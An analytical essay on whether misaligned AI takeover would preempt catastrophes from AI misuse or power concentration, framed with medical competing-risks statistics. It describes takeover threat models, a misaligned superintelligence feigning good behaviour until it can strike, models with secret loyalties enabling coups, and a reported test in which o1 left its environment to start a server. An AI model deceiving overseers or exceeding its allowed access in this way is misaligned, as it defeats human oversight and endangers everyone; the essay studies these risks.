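# Would misaligned AI preempt other AI catastrophes? Competing risks and the order of events

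## How risks are counted when the first catastrophe prevents the others

People who worry about advanced AI have several disasters in mind. One is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Another is misuse, where people deliberately cause great harm with AI that does what they ask. A third is power concentration, where a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

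Some people who think misalignment is likely give very little weight to misuse and power concentration, because they expect everyone to be dead before either can happen. If misaligned AI kills everyone in 2032, nobody is left in 2035 to release an engineered virus or set up a permanent dictatorship. People who hold this view can still think that misuse and power concentration are harmful and not hard to bring about. In this report, preemption means that one catastrophe prevents another by happening first.

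Whether the argument works depends on facts about AI and on how the risks are counted, which is easy to get wrong. Medical statisticians have long experience with this kind of counting, because a patient who dies of one cause can no longer die of another. They use the term "competing risks" for possible events of which the first to happen prevents the others.

### The risks and the claim

In misuse, unlike misalignment, the AI does what somebody wants. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended". The usual examples are AI-assisted biological weapons and national-scale cyberattacks. Barak (2026) gives both in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* and describes two routes to power concentration: inequality so extreme that a small overclass holds most of the wealth and political power, and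 bad actors who use AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states. Some writers also use "power concentration" for milder outcomes. The description rated in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality in general. The preemption argument concerns the extreme form, lasting control, because that is the form severe enough to list alongside extinction.

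The extreme outcome of misalignment is an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems take control of the world from humans, whether or not everyone dies. Most versions of the argument assume a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that society should prepare now for the many challenges that fast AI progress would bring, including new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy. They consider a sceptic's objection that a badly misaligned superintelligence would seize control, after which "the other challenges won't be relevant", but they reject the conclusion. Greg Colbourn, commenting on their forum post about the paper, accepts it. He puts the chance of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and says the other challenges "don't materialise" because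 they presuppose that humans are still in charge.

This claim concerns what will happen in a world that contains all the risks at once. It leaves open how dangerous misuse would be in a world without misalignment, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from conflating these two questions.

### One hundred patients

Suppose 100 elderly patients each have heart disease and a slow cancer. Heart disease kills 60 of them in the first few years, before the cancer kills anyone. The cancer later kills 20 of the remaining 40, and the other 20 survive both diseases.

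The cancer killed 20 of the 100 patients, which was half of the 40 who lived long enough to face it. *Cancer outcomes research* (Kalager, Adami and colleagues, 2021) explains when each kind of figure is useful. A health service planning its wards needs the first, which the paper calls a real-world probability. Someone comparing cancer care between two countries needs a figure that deaths from heart disease don't affect, so they ask how many patients would die of cancer in a hypothetical world where nothing else could kill them. If removing heart disease changed nothing else about these patients, that figure would be 50 in 100.

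The real-world probability of dying from a disease can change a lot even when the disease itself doesn't. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* (Lambert, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) compares a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old with identical cancer mortality rates. The older patient is less likely to die of the cancer because they will probably die of something else first. Similarly, someone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone soon will give a low probability to a catastrophe from misuse, mostly because they expect misalignment to kill everyone first.

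### The quantities and their formulas

The calculation starts with the hazard hₖ(t), the rate at which cause k produces an event at time t if no competing event has happened yet. For a patient still alive at t, the chance of dying from cause k in the next short interval is roughly hₖ(t) times the length of the interval. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* (Kipourou, Charvat and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard construction of the remaining quantities.

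Overall survival, S(t), is the chance that nothing at all has happened by time t. The hazards of all the causes add up, and survival decays at their combined rate:

S(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u) + …] du )

The realised probability of cause k is the chance that it happens, and happens before its rivals:

Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

To die of cancer on a particular day, a patient has to be alive that morning, which has probability S(u), and then die of cancer before night, which depends on hₖ(u). The integral adds up these daily probabilities, and statisticians call the result the crude probability or the cumulative incidence. Since S(u) depends on every hazard, a higher risk of dying of heart disease lowers the probability that the patient actually dies of cancer, even if the cancer hazard is unchanged.

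The stand-alone probability is the chance that the event would happen if its rivals vanished and nothing else changed. Statisticians say "net". Only the event's own hazard enters:

Pₖ(t) = 1 − exp( −∫₀ᵗ hₖ(u) du )

The risk share of a cause is its realised probability divided by the total probability of catastrophe, Fₖ / (F₁ + F₂ + …). In the patient example, heart disease has a share of 60/80, or 75%, and cancer has 25%.

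When one risk runs its course before the next begins, the integral collapses into something much simpler. Let the first risk have stand-alone probability p₁ and the second p₂, and let them be independent. Nothing competes with the first, so its realised probability is p₁. When the second begins, survival has already fallen to 1 − p₁. That factor multiplies every later term in the integral, so it comes outside, and what remains inside is p₂. The result:

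first risk: p₁  
second risk: p₂(1 − p₁)

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, this gives the same 60 and 20 as before. The total is p₁ + p₂(1 − p₁), which equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The last expression is the same whichever risk comes first, so the order changes how the total is divided between the causes but not its size.

Risks can also act at the same time. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with an imaginary drug trial. On placebo, patients die of the disease under study at a constant hazard of 1 and of everything else at 0.5. With constant hazards, each cause's share of the deaths equals its share of the combined hazard, so two thirds of the placebo patients eventually die of the disease and one third die of other causes. One treatment halves the disease hazard to 0.5 and leaves the other hazard unchanged, so half the patients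 eventually die of other causes. A naive reader would conclude that the drug causes the extra deaths. A second treatment cuts the disease hazard by 40% and the other hazard by 20%, to 0.6 and 0.4. It protects against other causes of death, but the proportion of patients who eventually die of them still rises from 33% to 40%, because fewer patients die of the disease first.

The stand-alone probability of a risk "if its rivals vanished" depends on how the rivals are removed. Koller and colleagues borrow an example about lung cancer. A new chemotherapy that eliminated lung cancer deaths would leave patients' other risks unchanged, but a campaign that eliminated the same deaths by getting people to stop smoking would also reduce deaths from heart disease. Survival would differ between the two cases, so data from the actual world, where lung cancer exists, cannot determine a single survival curve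 for a world without it. The formula above and the rule for risks in sequence both assume that removing one risk leaves the others unchanged, as the chemotherapy does. It is unclear whether AI risks are independent enough for that assumption to hold.

### Rival deaths are not dropouts

Researchers regularly confuse realised and stand-alone probabilities, most often when using a standard tool called the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival. At each death, the analyst calculates the fraction of patients under observation who survived that moment, then multiplies all these fractions together. Some patients leave a study early, perhaps because they move abroad. The analyst stops counting them from that date and assumes they still face the same risk of death as the patients who stayed.

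Now suppose an analyst who cares only about cancer records the patients who died of heart disease as if they had moved abroad. Those 60 patients drop out of the count, 40 remain, and 20 of those die of cancer. Estimated survival is 50%, and the analyst subtracts this from one to report a 50% probability of dying of cancer. The true number of cancer deaths is 20 in 100. The extra 30 appear because the calculation assumes that half of the 60 heart patients later died of cancer, although they were already dead. The same method gives 60% for heart disease, so the two estimates add up to 110 deaths among 100 patients, 20 of whom are still alive.

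Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, measured the size of the error in two sets of patients. The first was a registry of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder that brings a high risk of blood cancer and of early death from other complications. Of these, 120 developed blood cancer and 199 died without it. One minus Kaplan–Meier put the probability of blood cancer by age 40 at 47.8%, but counting the other deaths properly reduced it to 31.8%. At age 10, when few patients had died, the two methods barely differed (6.3% against 5.9%). The second set was 305 women treated for breast cancer, only 25 of whom died of something else, and the two estimates after 15 years were 18.6% and 17.6%. The error therefore grows as the competing event becomes more common, and it would be very large in estimates of other AI catastrophes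 if misalignment is thought to be close to certain.

The error is common among professionals. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals, all of patients who could die of more than one cause, and found that 24 had used Kaplan–Meier in this way. If the causes are independent, the method does estimate the stand-alone probability, and the only mistake is presenting that estimate as the share of patients who will actually die of the disease.

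### From patients to humanity

Extinction fits the competing-risks framework better than most medical endpoints do, since nothing can follow it. A catastrophe that leaves survivors is a harder case. Nobody can count extinctions in a registry, so the hazards here are judgements about a single future, but the rules for combining them are the same.

In *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk*, Rozendal (2019) observed that people often quote the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years on the condition that no other catastrophe happens in the meantime, which makes the figure roughly a stand-alone probability. Rozendal argued that to compare risks, one should discount each by the chance that another catastrophe happens first. A commenter on the post gave an extreme hypothetical example, in which a biological catastrophe has a 90% chance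 of wiping out humanity before 2030 and, if it doesn't, AI has a 90% chance of doing so between 2030 and 2050. The total probability of extinction is then 99%, with 90 percentage points from the biological catastrophe and only 9 from AI.

The AI in this example is as lethal as the biology, but it gets only 9% because it comes second, and in nine cases out of ten biology has already killed everyone. Adding the two 90% figures would give 180%, an impossible total like the 110 dead patients. In the preemption argument about AI, misalignment takes the place of biology in the commenter's example, and misuse and power concentration take the place of AI.

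The share of a later risk that this removes depends only on the size of the earlier one. Rozendal had met people who dismissed AI risk because they expected climate change to bring catastrophe sooner, and replied that even a 10% chance of climate catastrophe by 2050 would reduce the AI risk after that date by only a tenth. The table applies the sequence rule to this and other cases. The first row uses 10% for both risks, the second uses the patient example, the third uses the forum commenter's, and the last keeps the first risk at 90% but sets the second at 50%.

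| First risk | Second risk, if reached | Realised probability of the second | Total | Second risk's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 19% | 47% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

In the first row, the order of the risks hardly matters. Order matters a lot only when the earlier risk is also very likely, so the preemption argument requires misalignment to be both very likely and early.

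A competing event can also be beneficial. Satagopan and colleagues give the example of women with breast cancer who have their ovaries removed as a precaution. The operation prevents later ovarian cancer, so it is a competing event in a count of those cancers, just as death is, but it leaves the patient better off. Rozendal makes a similar point about humanity: if civilisation is likely to become secure at some date, risks after that date should be heavily discounted. The sceptic imagined by MacAskill and Moorhouse also relies on this kind of event, arguing that misaligned superintelligence would make other challenges irrelevant by taking over, and that aligned superintelligence would solve them. Misaligned takeover is like death in the medical example, while aligned superintelligence is more like the operation. The claim about aligned superintelligence needs its own evidence, because a high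 probability of misalignment does not support it.

### Three numbers that pass for one another

When someone gives a percentage for the risk from misuse, they may mean its stand-alone probability, its probability given survival so far, or its share of the total risk.

The stand-alone probability of a misuse catastrophe is how likely one would be if misalignment were not a problem. It's the natural number for judging misuse in its own right, but the wrong one for forecasting which catastrophe will actually happen.

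The probability given survival so far is what a patient wants to know some years after the diagnosis. For someone still alive at time s, it is [Fₖ(t) − Fₖ(s)] / S(s). In the patient example it equals the stand-alone probability, 50% for each, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. The two differ once some of a risk's own hazard is in the past. Suppose misuse carries a 20% chance of catastrophe per decade for two decades, with no rival risks. Its stand-alone probability over the whole period is 36%, but for people who reach the end of the first decade, the remaining probability is 20%. The two also differ when a rival risk is still ahead. The patients who survived to face the cancer were past the risk of heart disease, but people alive in 2030 may live in a world where nobody has built superintelligence yet, and misalignment could still preempt every other catastrophe.

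The risk share is a proportion, so it does not show how large the total is. In the first row of the table, a share of 47% corresponds to a realised probability of 9%, but if the total were ten times smaller, the same share would correspond to one of 0.9%. A share can also rise while the risk itself stays the same, as the share of deaths from other causes did in the drug trial.

Colbourn puts the chance of takeover at about 90% if someone builds superintelligence. The last row of the table combines this figure with the assumption, made only for the arithmetic, that misuse or power concentration would ruin half of the futures that escape takeover. On these assumptions, misuse and power concentration together make up about 5% of the danger. The same assumptions also imply that if misalignment went away and the other hazards stayed as they are, there would be an even chance of one of the other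 two ruining us anyway.

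## The case that misalignment would come first and take most of the risk

Colbourn's 90% is close to the figure that the best-known pessimists about AI give. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for the claim in its title. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025), written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, states the position more briefly. In it, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

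The essay explains why a superintelligence would kill everyone. It does not work out how much risk that leaves for misuse or power concentration, or treat the dangers as competing risks. To put the case in that form, one has to reconstruct it from what the pessimists believe about misalignment and their few remarks about other dangers.

This gives three arguments. One concerns timing, one concerns whether anybody could steer a superintelligence, and one is a subtraction from 100%. They rely on different premises, so an objection can refute one without refuting the others.

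### Why MIRI expects extinction

Developers create a modern AI by running a process that adjusts a vast quantity of numbers until the system does well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim at. MIRI expects training on long, hard problems to produce systems that keep pursuing an objective despite obstacles. Soares gave Mounk an early example in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. In 2024 OpenAI tested o1, a model it had trained mostly on maths puzzles, on a hacking exercise that required stealing files from several servers. The testers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so the model got out of the test environment, started the missing server and had it hand over the file.

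On this view, the AI's objectives will be loosely related to what its developers wanted. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and humans ended up liking ice cream and inventing contraception. A superintelligence with goals that far from the intended ones would have several reasons to get rid of people. Humans depend on air, sunlight and materials that it could use for something else, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Even if it didn't see them as a threat, the heat and waste from its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI thinks developers would have to get a superintelligence's goals right on the first attempt, because failure would leave nobody to try again. It therefore wants a worldwide halt until researchers know how to align such a system.

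### What the pessimists say about misuse

Soares makes the most direct comparison between misalignment and the problems of an obedient AI in the podcast interview *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (The Great Simplification, 2025). He says many people imagine a company telling an AI to make paperclips and the AI killing everyone in the process. If a very powerful AI did follow instructions exactly, he says, that would be a "big moral hazard", and humanity would face a hard question about who gets to instruct it. But he calls such problems "so much better than the problem we actually have", which is that someone can ask for paperclips and the AI will do something else.

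This remark ranks the problems by how bad they are. It does not give a probability for misuse or predict that misalignment will come first, so even the clearest statement from MIRI's leadership does not make the full competing-risks argument.

In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), host Spencer Greenberg told Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, that a controllable superintelligence would still worry him because of the power it would give to whoever controlled it. Bourgon agreed, and described a "hierarchy of challenges" in which the first is getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend, and the question of who should wield it arises only after that. He expects power concentration to be a serious problem for people who have solved alignment.

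In an essay on how AI might relate to human values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the impatience that sometimes goes with this view. He imagines someone asking Yudkowsky's followers whose values an aligned AI would have. They reply that everyone is about to be killed and the questioner is thinking about monkey politics. "You're fighting over the poisoned banana!" they say, in Carlsmith's paraphrase rather than Yudkowsky's own words. The reply combines two arguments. The first is that everyone will die soon. The second is that the prize would harm whoever won it, which would be true even if the harm took a long time.

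Carlsmith has some sympathy with the impatience. He compares people who jockey over AI to the nobles in *Game of Thrones* who keep feuding over a throne while an army of the dead marches on them. He still thinks the question deserves an answer, because of an idea he finds in Yudkowsky's work that pushing a slightly wrong goal to its extreme leaves a future with almost nothing of value. As usually stated, the idea isn't limited to AI. If it holds generally, a person who took over the world with an obedient superintelligence might also ruin the future, just because their values differed somewhat from everyone else's. Carlsmith doubts that humans are so badly aligned with one another, and thinks a great many would do far better. But a pessimist who relies on the idea should put a high probability on disaster if a human ends up in charge.

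### Preemption in time

Only the timing argument is strictly about preemption. As the earlier arithmetic showed, it holds only if misalignment is both very likely and early. The catastrophe must also be terminal, meaning that no other AI catastrophe can happen after it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose that misalignment has a stand-alone probability of 0.95, that misuse and power concentration together have one of 0.20, that the risks are independent, and that any misalignment catastrophe would come first. Misuse and power concentration could then cause a catastrophe only in the 5% of futures without one from misalignment, so their realised probability is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The total probability of catastrophe is 0.96, and they account for about 1% of it.

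If we change 0.95 to 0.10 and keep everything else the same, the realised probability of the other two rises to 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, about 64% of the total of 0.28.

MIRI's essay is mostly about the premise that misalignment is likely, but it also discusses at length whether the result would be terminal. Some optimists appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker. Horses were useful to people until the car arrived, and after that their numbers depended on how much people cared about them. If a takeover left survivors, the premise that misalignment is terminal would need more support.

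The argument that misalignment would come first depends on a short interval between when people can use AI to cause a catastrophe and when AI can take over by itself. In 2025, MIRI said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. But a forecast of dates doesn't settle the order of events, since bringing every AI danger forward by ten years would leave the order unchanged.

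MIRI has reasons to expect a short interval between AI that is powerful enough to be dangerous in human hands and AI that can take over. At the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. An AI that can do AI research could help improve its successors, and each improvement would speed up the next. As a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week, although physical experiments would slow them down. If AI moves through the human range that quickly, people will have little time to misuse it before it can take over. However, much weaker systems might already be enough for a catastrophe.

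Soares is less committed to rapid progress than this passage might suggest. He told Mounk that he is quite uncertain how fast things will go, and that speed has little bearing on whether a superintelligence could beat humanity in a fight. He may well be right, and the case for extinction doesn't require rapid progress. But the argument that misalignment would come first mostly does. If AI spent fifteen years just short of superintelligence, every terrorist group and aspiring dictator would have fifteen years to use it, even if extinction came at the end.

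### A superintelligence nobody can steer

If a superintelligence left everyone alone for thirty years, the timing argument would fail, because there would be time for someone to misuse it. But that person would still have to get it to do what they asked.

MIRI divides alignment into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment, which is getting the AI to adopt any chosen goal at all. Stories about wishes that go wrong illustrate the outer problem, because the genie does grant the wish. MIRI considers the inner problem more basic, and says that developers are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence. If so, neither someone who wants to rule the world nor someone who wants to cure cancer knows how to make one adopt that goal.

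For this reason, MIRI expects the same result whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds artificial superintelligence (ASI). Builders of an ordinary weapon have it and can threaten others with it, but MIRI writes that with ASI, "the ASI has you", so it expects that a dictator who won the race to build one would die along with everyone else.

The timing argument multiplies the hazard of misuse, however large, by a small chance that people are still alive. The steering argument lowers the hazard itself, because if nobody can steer a superintelligence, the hazard of misusing one is close to zero. The 0.20 in the example would then be too high, at least for the part that depends on superintelligence, regardless of when, or whether, misalignment killed everyone. The steering argument doesn't apply to weaker systems, which people can already steer fairly well.

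MIRI's own account of deception also weakens the steering argument. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to behave well until it can strike decisively, and perhaps to make itself indispensable in the meantime. Until then, it will probably do a lot of what its owner asks. That would not give anyone the lasting control that power concentration requires, since the AI would eventually turn on the owner too. But an owner who wants to release a virus needs the AI to obey only once. The steering argument is therefore considerably stronger against a permanent dictatorship than against a single act of mass destruction.

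### Subtracting from 100%

The last argument is that the probabilities of the different possible outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. If misaligned AI has a 90% chance of actually ending humanity in a world where all the other dangers are also present, then everything else, including the possibility that nothing goes wrong, has to fit into the remaining 10%. This limit is the same whether the other catastrophes would come before or after misalignment, and it requires no assumption about steering.

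The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if 90% is the overall probability of extinction from misaligned AI. MIRI's forecast is conditional on governments not responding aggressively, and MIRI wrote the essay hoping that they would. Soares told Mounk that humanity could still shut the technology down and that he does not regard the outcome as inevitable. If there is an even chance that governments impose an effective ban in time, the overall probability falls to 45%, which leaves up to 55% for everything else. Colbourn's figure is also conditional.

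In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) questions whether the condition will hold. Kraus points out that the years before superintelligence could bring visible trouble, such as lost jobs, autonomous weapons and bioterrorism, and that public alarm might lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks a claim that sweeping would need a book of its own.

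What a 90% forecast implies about the other risks also depends on how the forecaster reached it. Some forecasters might consider only whether a superintelligence would be aligned and whether it would win, and not what could happen before anyone built it. Their 90% would be close to a stand-alone probability, so subtracting it from 100% would not show how much is left for the other risks. A forecaster who had considered the earlier dangers could do that subtraction, but would already have decided most of the question of which catastrophe comes first in order to reach 90%.

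### How much depends on the probability of misalignment

The timing argument depends heavily on the probability of misalignment. The table repeats the illustrative calculation with other values for that probability. In every case, misalignment comes first, and misuse and power concentration together have a stand-alone probability of 20%.

| Misalignment | Misuse and power concentration, realised | Total | Their share |
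| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 90% | 2% | 92% | 2% |
| 75% | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| 25% | 15% | 40% | 38% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 64% |

The 99.5% in the top row is the figure that, according to Kraus, Yudkowsky gave the journalist Kevin Roose for Roose's chance of dying at the hands of AI. Although 99.5% and 90% both sound like near-certainty, 90% leaves twenty times as much probability for the other catastrophes in the table, because the chance of getting past misalignment rises from 0.5% to 10%.

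Misalignment can account for most of the risk without being close to certain. With these numbers, it makes up more than half of the total once its own probability passes about 17%. That probability would have to be much higher before we could treat misuse and power concentration as negligible, which is why the dispute over whether misalignment is nearly certain matters so much here.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that AI takeover is plausible but denies that the arguments establish near-certainty. It argues that they are compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%. In the table, the share of the other risks falls from 64% when the probability of takeover is 10% to 2% when it is 90%, so a reader who accepts the objection can conclude almost nothing about misuse from the timing argument.

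The reply supports its wider range with a story about gradual progress. Developers first train AI to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year, which people can still check. They then ask that AI to build a system that will reliably follow instructions on two-year tasks, and so on. Each system only has to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, so nobody has to align a superintelligence directly.

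Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated a plan of this kind. They write in their book that an AI able to solve the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". One commenter defended their confidence with the example of the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. The digit is certainly 0, because 10 is one of the numbers multiplied, but someone who had not noticed this might give each of the ten possible digits a one-in-ten chance. The example shows that near-certainty can be reasonable, but the digit has a one-line proof that anyone can check, and the case for extinction has no comparable proof.

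Kraus says the pessimists' confidence depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Extinction requires the pessimistic answer to all three. Kraus doesn't assign probabilities, but if each pessimistic answer had an 80% probability, given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be about 51%. For that to reach 95%, the three would need to average more than 98%.

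When Mounk asked Soares how he could be so certain about something so speculative, Soares said there are many reasons to expect failure, each sufficient by itself. Such an argument can support a very high probability. If three independent reasons each have a 60% chance of being right, there is a 94% chance that at least one is. But if the three are either all right or all wrong, the chance is still only 60%. Soares also told Mounk that his argument relies heavily on humans having very little ability to control such an AI. Several of his reasons seem to depend on that claim, and if they do, having many of them raises the probability less than it would if they were independent.

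Not everyone at MIRI has settled on 90%. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that he doesn't try to pin down an exact figure. On some days he would say there is a 75% chance that things go very badly, maybe more, and on more optimistic days perhaps 25%. He considers both unacceptable and wants the same international halt either way. In the table, though, lowering the chance from 75% to 25% raises the share of misuse and power concentration from 6% to 38%.

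## The case that misuse or a human seizure of power could come earlier

In every row of the last table, misalignment comes first. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, argues that deliberate misuse will come earlier. The foundation had estimated that if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it lost control of AGI. The essay argues that before AGI exists, some people will use systems nearly as capable to do deliberate harm, and that misaligned AGI can threaten humanity only if humanity survives that harm.

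If so, the 15% is the probability given that humanity survives the earlier stage, and the overall probability is lower. In the comments the author puts it "well below 5%". Earlier extinction could explain that whole reduction only if humanity had less than a one-in-three chance of surviving the earlier stage, and the author doesn't argue that misuse is so deadly. Preemption is only part of the reduction, because the lower figure also counts futures in which work against misuse makes alignment easier, and futures in which harm from AI leads to restrictions on research, as happened with nuclear and biological weapons.

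### Why people would need less capable AI

An AI takeover requires a system that can defeat humanity. A person who wants to do harm already has the goal, and probably some money and the ability to act in the physical world, so AI has to supply only what is missing. One author expects AI to improve in steps, with each new system soon reaching the public. OpenAI stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but these were among the first things people made with a similar program, Stable Diffusion, when it became freely available.

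The argument is that AI needs less capability to let people cause a catastrophe than to take over by itself. If so, and if capability rises steadily, there will be a period in which people could use AI to cause a catastrophe but AI could not yet take over.

A comment under the essay gives a reason to think that M is no higher than T. Suppose someone tells every new model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. A model that could do this for another goal could presumably also do it on request, perhaps a little sooner. Another commenter replied that this disaster would come so close in time to one from ordinary misalignment that preventing it would gain hardly any time. The reply seems right. The thought experiment shows that M isn't above T, but not whether the gap is ten years or a week. It also assumes that the model obeys, which MIRI would not accept for anything near superintelligence.

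Even a wide gap between when the hazards begin does not establish which catastrophe will happen first. Heart disease kills far more people than drowning, even though people can drown from birth and rarely die of heart disease before middle age. Misuse will come first only if its hazard is high enough for long enough to cause a catastrophe before AI reaches T.

The claim that harmful people already exist also needs qualifying, because most of them don't want everyone dead. Those who do are presumably a tiny minority. The essay's own examples range from a man who wants revenge on an ex to political parties that want to manipulate an election. People who want power are much more common than people who want everyone dead, but they want to stay alive to use it.

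### Coups and lasting rule

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Seizing a government has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. With enough AI workers, a small group might not need them. The group would also have an advantage over everyone else, because developers have access to their best systems first. Hadshar notes that companies already use some models they have not released.

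The most concrete scenario for a human seizure of power is a military coup. Hadshar describes several ways someone could gain control of enough military AI. The armed forces might train their systems to obey a head of state instead of the law. A developer might give its models secret loyalties, so that they pass every test but still serve a few people when it matters. Or a group with a large lead in hacking might take over other people's systems. The force would not need to be large, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Once in charge, the group could use surveillance and AI-run security to stay in power without depending on soldiers or taxpayers who might turn against it.

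A coup of this kind doesn't seem to require superintelligence, since obedient military systems of roughly human ability, a level below T, might be enough. But the coup would give the group control of only one country, and Hadshar concedes that there may be a long path from taking one institution to making all the important decisions about the future. Coups in mature democracies have also been extremely rare so far, so the hazard is hard to estimate from history.

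The routes to worldwide control in Hadshar's account rely on much more advanced AI. In one, a developer's AI systems improve themselves until the developer can outthink whole countries. In another, the developer earns so much from a monopoly on AI that it outgrows the rest of the world's economy. Both routes need AI close to T or beyond it, so they give little support to the claim that people would seize power first. 80,000 Hours itself ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem.

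### Which hazards have begun

The clearest evidence that misuse is becoming possible concerns biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines two thresholds for this risk in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had led the company to conclude, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

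This is a company's assessment of its own product, and the phrase "treated as" is a precaution that doesn't show anyone could make a weapon. The assessment also describes what the model could do without safeguards. The public version has filters that try to block such requests, although they can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously missed. As a result, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by known weapons to "low".

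Some people may have tried to use AI to develop biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), the company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that "could support" such development. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons and of worrying results in trials of how much AI helps people with biology. The quoted phrases don't establish what the scientists intended or how close anyone came to succeeding.

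The best public experiment suggests the opposite, or at least doesn't clearly support the same conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

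The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Participants with AI also tended to get further through a task before stopping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Much laboratory skill is hard to put into words, so watching someone do the work may teach it better than reading a chatbot's instructions.

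So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. If a similar effect carried over to real attempts, AI would have raised an existing hazard by about 40%, which is much less than in the essay's scenario, where a capable tool enables malicious people to cause a catastrophe.

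A real project would be harder than the trial, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. But the models are more than a year old and people have become better at using AI since, so the trial may understate how much AI can help now. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5, which concerns a newer model and a person with some technical background. Together they suggest that misuse of known weapons is becoming easier, though we don't know by how much.

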